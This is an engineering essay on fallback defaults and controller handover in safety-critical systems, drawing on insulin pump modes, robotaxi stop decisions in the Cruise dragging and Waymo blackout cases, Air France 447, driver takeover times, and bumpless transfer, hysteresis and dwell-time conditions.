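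Stopping insulin is safer at first, but pumps use insulin that acts for only a few hours, so a person whose pump has stopped soon has almost none. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a 2026 case report on a child using an automated pump, describes how pressure on the sensor produced false low readings, which led the pump to reduce or stop insulin for a short time. Glucose often rebounded to a high level afterwards. No data were missing, so a default for lost readings would not have applied.

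No default can remove insulin that the pump has already delivered. After a large enough overdose, the person has left the recoverable region, so stopping the pump is not enough to prevent dangerously low blood sugar, and the person also has to eat.

### What current pumps do

Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* and the MiniMed 780G guide from Medtronic describe different responses from Omnipod's when readings stop:

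| System | First response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | Stays fully automated for up to 20 minutes | The lower of the learned rate and the manual rate, until readings return |
| Tandem Control-IQ | Keeps working for up to 20 minutes | The preset rate, limited to 3 units an hour, until the sensor reconnects |
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a fixed rate based on past delivery, for up to 4 hours | Manual mode, with the preset rate |

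All three systems err on the side of too little insulin at some point. Omnipod takes the lower of two rates, Tandem caps the preset rate, and Medtronic uses a fixed rate meant to minimise the risk of low glucose.

The pumps limit how long insulin can stay paused. If the Omnipod 5 had already paused insulin when the readings stopped, it can keep it paused for up to an hour in total, then must resume. In the 780G's manual mode, a pause triggered by low glucose ends after two hours even if the sensor still reads low, and the pump sounds an alarm.

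The Omnipod app shows "Limited" after 20 minutes without readings. After an hour, an alarm sounds and repeats every 15 minutes until the user acknowledges it, then every hour until readings return. The 780G gives a lost-signal alert after about 30 minutes and shows a countdown to manual mode.

When automation fails, the 780G first uses a rate taken from its own records for up to four hours, and the Omnipod 5 uses the preset basal rate only when it is the lower one. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it states that all existing automated systems return to the preset rate when they fail. But a wrong preset rate can affect users of all three systems, and the article warns that it may leave them with persistent highs or lows.

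### How often users fall back

In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (2022), 4,120 users had their pumps in automated mode 94 percent of the time. They left that mode an average of 0.9 times a week. The pump forced 0.4 exits a week, or about 21 a year per user, and users chose the rest.

*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2022), a trial of adolescents and adults, recorded 1.2 exits a week. Of these, 0.5 a week happened when the fixed rate reached its time limit because the user had not calibrated the sensor or the sensor had expired. About a quarter of all exits happened overnight, when a user may sleep through an alarm.

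That trial had no ketoacidosis and no serious harm from the device in more than 20,000 participant-days, which implies around 3,000 exits. At 95 percent confidence, this rules out a risk of ketoacidosis above about 1 in 1,000 exits, but not a smaller one. People in a trial also get closer supervision than most.

The Omnipod 5 seldom uses its fallback. In *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (2025), the median user spent 96 percent of the time fully automated and 2 percent, about half an hour a day, in the limited state. Another group of adults, in *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®* (2026), averaged 91 percent of the time in automated mode.

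Frequent fallbacks can lead people to stop using a system. Medtronic's earlier 670G forced so many exits from automated mode and sounded so many alarms that some users gave it up, according to *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System* (2025). In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* (2020), children and adolescents using an earlier automated system had 8.4 exits a week at first and 4.2 by the third month. Of the 71 young Australians in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (2022), ten stopped using automation. The group's average time in automated mode fell from 78 percent after four weeks to 63 percent after six months. People stop for many reasons, so these figures don't measure the effect of forced exits alone.

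Manufacturers have responded by making exits from automated mode rarer. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes an earlier pump that allowed only 90 minutes at a fixed rate before switching to manual mode, compared with the 780G's four hours. In June 2026 Omnipod announced an update that it said would keep users in automated mode with fewer interruptions. These changes should preserve more of the benefit, but they also give users less practice with the fallback and fewer chances to find out that it no longer works.

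### Defaults that go out of date

A preset value can become outdated as the need changes. Suppose a child's manual rate is still 0.5 units an hour, but the child now needs 1. Without readings, the Omnipod and Tandem pumps would both deliver 0.5, half of what the child needs. Now suppose an adult's manual rate is 1.5 units an hour, but the need has fallen to 1. If Omnipod's learned rate is correct, its pump delivers 1, while Tandem's delivers 1.5. Using the lower of the manual and learned rates, as Omnipod does, protects against an old setting that is too high, which is the more urgent danger, but not against one that is too low.

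Users can easily overlook an outdated setting on the Omnipod 5, because changing the manual programme has no effect on the automated dose. Tandem's algorithm uses the preset basal rate in its normal calculations, according to the *Basal Tuner* article, so a wrong rate may show up in everyday results. This is a good argument for using the fallback value in the channel's normal operation, although an outdated value can then impair the channel.

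A setting can go out of date within a day during illness. British hospital guidance, *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* (2024), recommends switching automation off for inpatients who are unwell, so that they and their diabetes team can adjust the manual settings as their needs change. Manual mode is safer then because people are watching the settings.

A baseline can also go out of date while its settings are still correct, because the rest of the system has come to depend on the channel. Suppose a chemical reactor runs 20 degrees below its temperature limit, and its baseline lets the temperature swing by 15 degrees either way. A learned channel cuts the swings to 3 degrees, so the managers raise the operating temperature to 5 degrees below the limit to get more product. If the channel now trips, the baseline will let the temperature go 10 degrees over the limit, even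 though it passed all its tests at the old operating temperature.

A fallback that nobody uses can also break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults appear at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and engineers test every $T$ years, the chance that the fallback fails when needed averages about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a shut-off valve sticks once in 50 years on average, the chance that it is stuck when needed is 5 percent with a test every five years and 1 percent with a test every year. Plants often test such valves without interrupting production by moving them a small part of the way, which shows that they are not stuck.

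Different tests expose these problems:

- Average the channel's output over a month. If a gain has averaged 1.4, the baseline is too weak by itself, and switching the channel off will cut every command by 29 percent.
- Calculate what the fallback would have done while the channel was in control. Medtronic's *What's new with the MiniMed™ 780G system* (2025) describes a message that appears when the manual pattern would deliver more insulin than the user typically needs.
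- Disconnect the sensor on a test bench and measure the value that reaches the motor or valve. This catches a gain that drops to 0 instead of 1, and a schedule that nobody filled in.
- Switch the channel off in real operation, at a quiet time and with someone ready to take over. This is the only one of the four tests that shows how the whole system responds, and it needs repeating after any change in how people run the system.

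An insulin pump's schedule can be empty. In manual mode, the 780G delivers no basal insulin if the user has not saved a basal rate, and Medtronic warns that no message will appear. To guard against this, the pump does not start automation until a manual pattern exists. However, some pump errors restore the factory settings, after which the user must re-enter the pattern.

### Computing a new controller

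When conditions change, a system can calculate a new controller instead of relying on an old default. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) describe a method for conditions the designers did not plan for, and test it on a simulated autonomous ship.

The method divides the ship's surroundings into situations, for example by whether there are no, a few or many vessels of a certain type nearby and whether the time to a possible collision is short or long. Engineers use test data to estimate the chance that each situation leads to each of the others or to a failure. The ship updates these chances as it sails, and a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the risk of failure over the next 50 situations. If the risk is above a set bound, the software finds the worst situation and changes the controller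 so that the ship makes an emergency stop there. It then recalculates the risk and does the same for further situations until the risk is within the bound or too many situations lead to a stop.

Suppose a ship in open water has a 20 percent chance at each step of entering a crowded stretch. Once there, it has a 30 percent chance of a near collision and otherwise returns to open water. Over 50 steps, the risk of a near collision is 93 percent. If faster traffic raises the 30 percent to 40, the risk rises to 97 percent. Stopping in the crowded stretch reduces the calculated risk to zero, but the ship will almost certainly reach such a stretch within 50 steps and end its voyage there.

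These risks are absurdly high, but the ship test allowed a near-collision risk of up to 95 percent, so the controller in the first case would have passed. Vázquez and colleagues ran 20 variants in which random disturbances made a fixed controller break at least one requirement. Their method met the requirements in 14 of them, removing at most four situations. The procedure can therefore restore compliance with a bound, but meeting one this loose is little evidence of safety at sea.

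A stricter bound needs much more data. To keep the risk of a near collision below 95 percent over 50 situations, the average risk in each must be below about 5.8 percent. Showing that at 95 percent confidence would take roughly 50 situations without a near collision. Showing that the risk over the same 50 situations is below 1 percent would take about 15,000. A ship that has just met unfamiliar conditions has no such record, so its new guarantee depends on guesses about the probabilities.

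The calculations took seconds, which may be fast enough for a ship but not for an aircraft. They also grow quickly as properties are added. Three levels for each of two vessel types and two for the time to collision give 18 situations and up to 324 transitions between them. Adding two more properties with three levels each gives 162 situations and over 26,000 transitions.

The guarantee also assumes that a stopped ship is safe, because in the model a ship cannot fail after it stops. In six of the 20 variants, the method found no acceptable controller, so a ship using it would still need a preset default for those cases and for the seconds before the method returns an answer.

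### Picking a default

For a particular hazard, these questions narrow the choice:

1. Which parts have failed? If only the channel has failed and the baseline can cope in the present conditions, use the neutral value. If the baseline depends on the same lost input, choose another default.
2. How fast does the right value change? If the last value was good, hold it for no longer than $(e - e_0)/r$. An insulin pump that holds a raised dose has minutes.
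3. Does a schedule or simple model still have working inputs, and has anyone checked it since the system last changed? If so, use it once the held value expires.
4. Which error does harm sooner, too much or too little? If the remaining estimates are doubtful, lean toward the slower harm and set a time limit before it becomes serious.
5. Can someone repair the fault within that limit, and will an alarm reach them in time? If not, no fixed value is enough, and the fallback has to be an action such as stopping a vehicle or calling on a person to take over, which has dangers of its own.

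## When stopping or handing over to a person is not safe

A driverless car that cannot carry on usually stops, while an airliner's autopilot hands control to the pilots. Stopping is safe only if the car can reach a good place to stop without hitting anyone, and handing over is safe only if the person taking over can understand the situation in time.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition". A person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) uses the same definition.

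The definition of a minimal risk condition does not require a safe stopping place. Under J3016, the car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes first or even drive back to its depot. ISO's standard distinguishes a straight stop, a stop within the lane and a stop on the road shoulder. J3016 mentions a "limp-home mode", in which the car continues with limited speed or steering. This is a way of reaching a minimal risk condition, not an example of one, because the car is still moving.

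| Fallback | What has to be true | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Traffic behind can stop or get past | A collision from behind, or a blocked road |
| Stop at the roadside | The car can still steer and see, and the way there is clear | Hitting someone on the way |
| Drive on with reduced capability | The remaining parts are good enough for the road ahead | The fault gets worse, or the car is too slow for the traffic |

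ISO describes the manoeuvre as an attempt to stop as safely as possible, not as quickly as possible, and allows the car to break traffic rules in the process. Once the manoeuvre starts, it is latched, so the automated system cannot return to normal by itself. A temporary stop by a system that can still drive does not count.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, points out that the risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any objective sense (Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Documents from the regulation's drafting use "mitigated risk condition" instead. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith dislikes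 the new term and wants SAE to set a minimum standard for the condition itself (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*).

### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco and then moved off again with her underneath. The main accounts are two reports that Cruise commissioned: a legal review by Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman, who combined the two timelines, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

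The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her toward the robotaxi. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, but the robotaxi sent its braking command only a quarter of a second before it hit her. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

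About a twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Pulling over was a reasonable default for a minor collision, since a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard to others. But it was safe only if the car could move without hurting anyone, and here it could not. The collision software had classified the run-over as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but it had its position wrong and did not detect this. Moving would therefore have achieved little.

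The software chose the fallback using the same perception that had just failed. The software had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, and afterwards it briefly detected her legs in a side camera but did not identify them. A fallback that depends on knowing what is around the car is a poor choice just after the car has hit something it could not identify.

Before moving the car, the software would have to be almost certain that no one is under it. Suppose waiting in the lane for a minute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a second serious crash, and dragging someone does about as much harm as such a crash. Moving at once is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. After a collision with an object that might be a person, that chance is surely much higher.

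Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. Cruise's remote staff were connected by video and audio within five seconds of the impact and could see that the car had hit a pedestrian, but the car had already started pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have wanted to clear the lane quickly because of public criticism of stranded robotaxis. That August, a long line of stationary Cruise cars had clogged the streets of the city's North Beach district.

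A cruder fallback limited the harm. The pedestrian's body caused a wheel to slip, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the car entered a degraded mode that slowed it to a halt. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software still hadn't detected her, but to stop the car it only needed to detect that the car wasn't moving as it should.

### Waiting for an answer in the dark

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to wait for remote help when they were unsure. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to cross. In some cases, however, the car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and stays stopped until it gets an answer. The worker advises the car on the safest action but does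 not drive it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

At first this worked. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out by noon, but requests did not rise far above normal until about 5 p.m. It also reported that the remote workers then fell behind, that some cars stood at junctions waiting for them, and that it suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

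Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, nearly two per car. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says the total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

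*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of over two and a half hours, most of it on hold. The agency thinks many incidents went unrecorded because staff were too busy to write them down.

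The waiting cars were stable and stopped, but most of them resumed by themselves, so under ISO's wording they were probably pausing during a drive rather than in a minimal risk condition. This affects how regulators classify the cars, because a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person, whereas a Level 3 system may rely on a person to do so. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not.

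### One car and eight hundred

A single car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but other drivers can usually get round it. Waiting failed as a default in San Francisco because one cause made many cars wait at once, and they all needed help from the same group of remote workers.

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten remote workers, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If each car normally asks once in 80 minutes of driving, ten requests arrive a minute and hardly anyone waits. Now a power cut makes each car ask once in 20 minutes. Requests arrive at 40 a minute, and the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 20. This happens when 400 cars are stationary, each for an average of 20 minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo would not tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.)

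Requests rose only fourfold, but the fleet went from almost no waiting to half its cars standing still. Tests on one car would not reveal this, because one car always gets a prompt answer. Doubling the staff or halving the requests would remove most of the queue.

Blocked streets also increase faster than stopped cars. If a street has two lanes in one direction and each is independently blocked 1 percent of the time, both are blocked 0.01 percent of the time. If each is blocked 20 percent of the time, both are blocked 4 percent of the time, so stopped cars become 20 times as common and blocked streets 400 times as common. The real effect is probably worse, because one stopped car traps others behind it. Smith observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers may have to free particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats every car separately.

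The harm from each further stop depends on how many cars have already stopped, so a designer who estimates the expected harm from the fallback, $rH$, for one car will set it too low for a fleet. An individual car cannot measure how many others have stopped, so somebody has to monitor the whole fleet.

Such a monitor could have acted earlier in the afternoon. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure", in which the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. By the time it did, suspending the service could not clear the streets quickly. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Suspension stops new trips, but it doesn't move a car that is already waiting, and a car heading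 for its depot may meet more dark signals.

Waymo's main changes were to the requests. An alert now warns staff when questions about dead signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to contact a remote worker at a dark signal, a Waymo manager told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Waymo described the old checks as a precaution from its early deployment that it was refining for its current scale. The default had become outdated even though the setting hadn't changed, as an insulin rate does when a child outgrows it.

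The remedy adds some risk, because a car that crosses without checking with a remote worker may cross when it shouldn't. Waymo argues that its cars recognise dead signals correctly in most situations. That seems plausible after 7,000 crossings, but the company has not published how often its remote workers told a car to wait.

The change also covers only one cause of mass stoppages. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and crews had to tow several whose batteries had run out (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, citing NBC Bay Area). A message from a remote worker cannot move a car with an empty battery. New state rules let local officials use geofencing to limit driverless cars' access to certain areas in an emergency (ABC7 News, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). This should help keep cars out of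 an area, but it should help less with cars already stuck inside. During the power cut, the city sent two "avoid the area" messages about the burning building, and a Waymo car was still blocking the street minutes later.

### Closing the freeways

An operator can reduce the need for emergency stops by keeping cars off roads where they perform badly. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

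Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, although the order applied only to California (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars kept running on local roads, so in learned-channel terms, the regulator switched off one operating domain and left the rest on. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, which makes the switch latched.

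The company applies this kind of fallback when it plans a route, before the passenger gets in, so no car has to find a safe place to stop at 65 mph. It also keeps cars off the type of road where stopping in the lane is most dangerous. However, journeys are longer, and cars may encounter more pedestrians and junctions if the same trips move to city streets.

Closing one domain works only if the fault is confined to it, and here it probably wasn't. One of the freeway incidents involved a car that tried to pass a police vehicle holding back traffic. Waymo's 20 November recall covers both closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Those junctions are on the local roads that stayed open. They are also common in power cuts, and police had to direct traffic at some in December 2025. A car that crosses more decisively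 because it has data about the blackout still has to detect the officer. Waymo is correcting the fault with a software update while the cars remain in service.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when its automation switched off and left the pilots to fly. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, describes what followed.

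The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the readings became inconsistent. At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight control computers also switched from their normal law to an alternate one. The normal law prevents the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft, which means losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The alternate law lacks that protection, which depends partly on the airspeed readings that had become unreliable.

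Each of these responses was fail-closed, and each was defensible on its own. An autopilot that follows a false airspeed can fly an aircraft into a stall or an overspeed. But together the responses left the crew with an aircraft that was harder to fly, at night and in turbulence, while its instruments were unreliable and the captain was resting outside the cockpit.

The aircraft was still flying normally when the autopilot disconnected. The procedure for lost airspeed required the co-pilots to set a known pitch and thrust, but neither did, and the one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet the crew never identified the stall. The airspeed readings had become valid again within about a minute of the disconnection, but the autopilot stayed off. The aircraft hit the Atlantic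 four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

The stall warning also had a dangerous default. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the alarm. The alarm therefore stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall and restarted when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Silencing the alarm when a reading is invalid makes sense if false alarms are the main concern, but a confused crew can take the silence as confirmation that the danger has passed.

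The default relied on the pilots to recognise lost airspeed and apply the procedure. They had not trained to apply it, or to fly the aircraft manually, at high altitude. The BEA examined thirteen earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and none of those crews lost control. But with only thirteen cases, the rate of losing control could still have been as high as about 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

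If the automation had stayed on and held the last good pitch and thrust for a minute, it would probably have carried this aircraft through the loss of data. That is close to the crew's written procedure. But someone still has to take over if the readings don't return, so the case is stronger against handing over suddenly, with reduced protection, to people with little practice than against handing over at all.

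### How long a driver needs

A Level 3 car also hands over to a person, who may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes. SAE International expects such a car to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. Experiments suggest that several seconds is enough for many drivers but much too short for some.

In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving, most of them in simulators, and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 mph a car covers about 85 metres in that time. The average includes many urgent situations, in which drivers react faster. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at 70 mph the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres.

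Drivers can also take back the controls before they are ready to drive well. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation disengaged. In an experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers who had five seconds before reaching an obstacle acted sooner than those who had seven, but handled the situation worse. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign that the warning came too late.

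So a designer cannot just take the average time drivers need to take over and add a small margin. If the car will leave its permitted conditions in ten seconds and the driver needs longer than that, nothing controls the car in the meantime. J3016 covers this case with a "failure mitigation strategy", which brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. The car then stops in a traffic lane, possibly on a fast road, and the designer has to show that this stop is safe too.

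Waymo's remote staff had an easier task than the Airbus crew, because the car was stationary and needed only a yes or no. The delay came from waiting in a queue for someone to become free. Takeover time for remote staff includes this wait, and should be judged by how long it is on the worst day.

### How often does stopping help?

There are still good reasons to stop. The energy in a crash grows with the square of the speed, so slowing from 30 mph to 15 removes three-quarters of it. Braking needs fewer working parts and less knowledge of the surroundings than pulling over. It is also easier to test. The first part of ISO's standard sets out test procedures only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop, which it describes as the two simplest types. Stopping can also work without a correct diagnosis, as it did when the Cruise car's wheel slipped.

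Published figures don't show how often stopping prevents harm. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times in San Francisco, but that count comes with no estimate of what would have happened if they hadn't. The city received reports of 42 incidents, which suggests that most stops caused no recorded trouble, even if the true number of incidents was several times higher. If one stop in 1,000 prevented a collision, the cars avoided one or two collisions that day, which might justify a good deal of congestion. If the rate was one in 100,000, they probably avoided none, and there was no benefit to offset the ambulance's delay.

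Official reports may not show when a car has stopped somewhere unsafe. SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (April 2026) explained that the draft UN regulation required a report when a car failed to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), but not when it reached one by stopping in an unsafe place. A car that stopped across an ambulance's route would therefore count as a success.

The operators could produce a better estimate from data they should already have. Each time a car requests confirmation, its software could record what it would have done without an answer, and the operator could compare this with the remote worker's reply. If the two differ in only a few cases, the operator can examine those closely and work out how many would have ended in a collision.

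## Handing over smoothly and turning the channel back on

Switching a machine from one controller to another can disturb it even when both controllers work properly. This problem usually comes up twice, once when the channel trips and again when it returns to service.

### Why the switch itself can do harm

Suppose an aircraft needs 8 degrees of rudder to hold its course in a steady crosswind. The baseline supplies 5 degrees and the learned channel adds 3. If the channel trips, the rudder command drops by 3 degrees at once, and the aircraft swings off course until the baseline supplies the missing 3 degrees.

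Many baselines do this with an integrator, a running total of past errors that keeps growing until the error is gone. An integrator causes a different problem in a separate fallback controller that has been calculating commands that aren't used, because its total keeps growing in response to an error those commands can't reduce. Suppose the total grows by 0.2 degrees of rudder per second for each degree off course, and the learned controller has left the aircraft half a degree off course for a minute. The fallback has then built up 6 degrees of rudder, and it applies all 6 when it takes over.

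The machine is also likely to be in a bad state when the fallback takes over, because monitors trip when something has already gone wrong. The machine may be off course, rotating or moving too fast.

Switching between two commands can be harmful even when both are acceptable. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pacemaker with two controllers, where switching from 65 to 120 beats a minute can make the patient dizzy.

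### Starting from the last command

Bumpless transfer sets the incoming controller's memory so that its first command equals the outgoing controller's last one. If the incoming controller adds an integrator total $I$ to $K$ times the present error $e$, the software sets

$$I = u_{\text{last}} - Ke$$

If the last command was 8 degrees, $K$ is 2 and the error is 0.5, the integrator starts at 7 and the first command is 8 degrees. Controllers with more complicated memories need more information. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) sets the incoming controller's state from its recent signals.

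Another method is to have each controller calculate only the change in the command. A shared integrator adds up the changes, so a new controller always continues from the present command. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) used this to switch between two types of controller, and the command stayed smooth both at rest and partway through a movement. In a simulated electrical circuit, *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024) found that a smooth handover prevented oscillations that could burn out components.

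All these methods assume that the last command was reasonable. If the channel failed by commanding 20 degrees of rudder, the formula sets the integrator to 19 and the baseline starts by repeating the faulty command. With the aircraft 5 degrees off course, the integrator from the earlier example would reduce that command by only 1 degree a second. After a fault, the software should match a command from before the fault or accept a jump.

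### Fading, and what it costs

A timed fade lowers the switch $s$ gradually from 1 to 0. If the fade is linear and lasts $T$ seconds, a constant bad correction has the same total effect as if the channel had stayed fully on for $T/2$ seconds.

Fading also delays the fallback. The car that needed 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s would need 26 m if the software brought the brakes in evenly over one second. The monitor would then have to trip 7.25 m earlier, so it would interrupt more approaches that the learned controller could have completed safely.

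A planned shutdown doesn't have this conflict. *Input Dexterity and Output Negotiation in Feedback-Linearizable Nonlinear Systems* (2026) simulates a system that has to give up one of its control inputs. Cutting the input off disturbed an important output, but driving the input smoothly to zero first avoided the disturbance.

The length of the fade should therefore depend on the reason for it. A sudden extreme command calls for an immediate cut, even if the passengers feel a jolt. An operator who turns off a healthy channel for maintenance can fade it out over ten seconds. Returning to service is rarely urgent, so the channel can nearly always fade in slowly.

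### Weighted Simplex

Ramakrishna and colleagues went further and blended the two controllers all the time. In their weighted Simplex strategy, the command is

$$u = W u_{\text{adv}} + (1-W)\,u_{\text{base}}$$

where $W$ can take any value from 0 to 1. They tested it on a small camera-guided car. A neural network proposed one steering angle, and a conventional lane-detection program proposed another. A second learning program chose $W$ and the speed, with rewards for going fast and staying in the middle of the track. It settled on a $W$ of about 0.95 on straights and 0.8 in bends.

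At 0.65 m/s, the highest speed tested, the car left the track 3 times in ten laps with the blend. It had left the track 8 times with the network and 10 times with the lane-detection program, counting only the bends. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the blend reduced these departures by 60 percent compared with the network.

However, each decision took 130 milliseconds on average, compared with about 80 for either controller alone. The weight also moved in steps of 0.05, so switching fully from one controller to the other would take 20 decisions, or 2.6 seconds. At 0.4 m/s the car would cover about a metre in that time, and it needed to start turning at least 9 cm from the edge.

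The blend therefore suits two controllers that are each slightly wrong in different places, but it offers little protection if one fails suddenly. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend it only for systems that can tolerate occasionally breaking a limit. Their fallback also became unreliable above 0.35 m/s, so it was not a safe one. In systems with hard limits, a blend of two sound controllers can be unstable, and Jäger and colleagues consider blends hard to certify for reasons like this.

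### Chattering

The simplest rule is to switch the channel back on as soon as the reading falls below the trip threshold. But with a single threshold, noise can carry the reading back and forth across it, making the system chatter, or switch rapidly between controllers. Chattering wears out motors and valves, and every switch jolts the system.

Hysteresis uses a lower threshold for switching on than for switching off. Suppose a monitor takes ten readings a second, the trip threshold is 5, and the reading hovers around 5 with random noise whose standard deviation is 1:

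| Threshold for switching back on | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | About five switches a second |
| 3 | The channel stays off for about 4 seconds on average |
| 1 | The channel stays off for about 53 minutes on average |

The gap has to be several times the size of the noise, but a wide gap can keep a healthy channel off for a long time.

The thresholds can also be regions of the machine's state. *Hybrid LQG-Neural Controller for Inverted Pendulum System* uses one region for giving control to a neural network and another for taking it away. The network should receive control only when the pendulum has settled, and a settled pendulum stays in the first region instead of swinging through it quickly.

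Hysteresis cannot prevent repeated switching if the channel itself causes the bad readings. Once the channel is off, the reading falls well below both thresholds, so the monitor turns the faulty channel back on and the cycle repeats, perhaps every few seconds. Good readings while the channel is off are evidence about the baseline, so the decision to turn the channel back on needs other evidence about the channel itself.

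### How long to wait

Switching too often can destabilise a machine even if both controllers are stable and there is no noise. To find out how often is too often, engineers give each controller a score $V$, which measures how far the machine is from its target and works rather like stored energy. While a controller is running, its score falls at a rate of at least $\lambda$, so that $dV/dt \le -\lambda V$. The two controllers score the same state differently, so the score can rise at a switch, by a factor of at most $\mu$. After $N$ switches in $t$ seconds,

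$$V(t) \le \mu^{N} e^{-\lambda t}\, V(0)$$

If the average time between switches is $\tau$, then $N$ is about $t/\tau$, and the score shrinks in the long run if

$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}$$

This is the average dwell-time condition. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Hafstein and Tanwani, 2023) states it in this form for linear systems. If $\mu$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 0.5 per second, $\tau$ must be more than 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. Switching every 2 seconds could multiply the score by 1.47 each time, while switching every 4 seconds would multiply it by at most 0.54.

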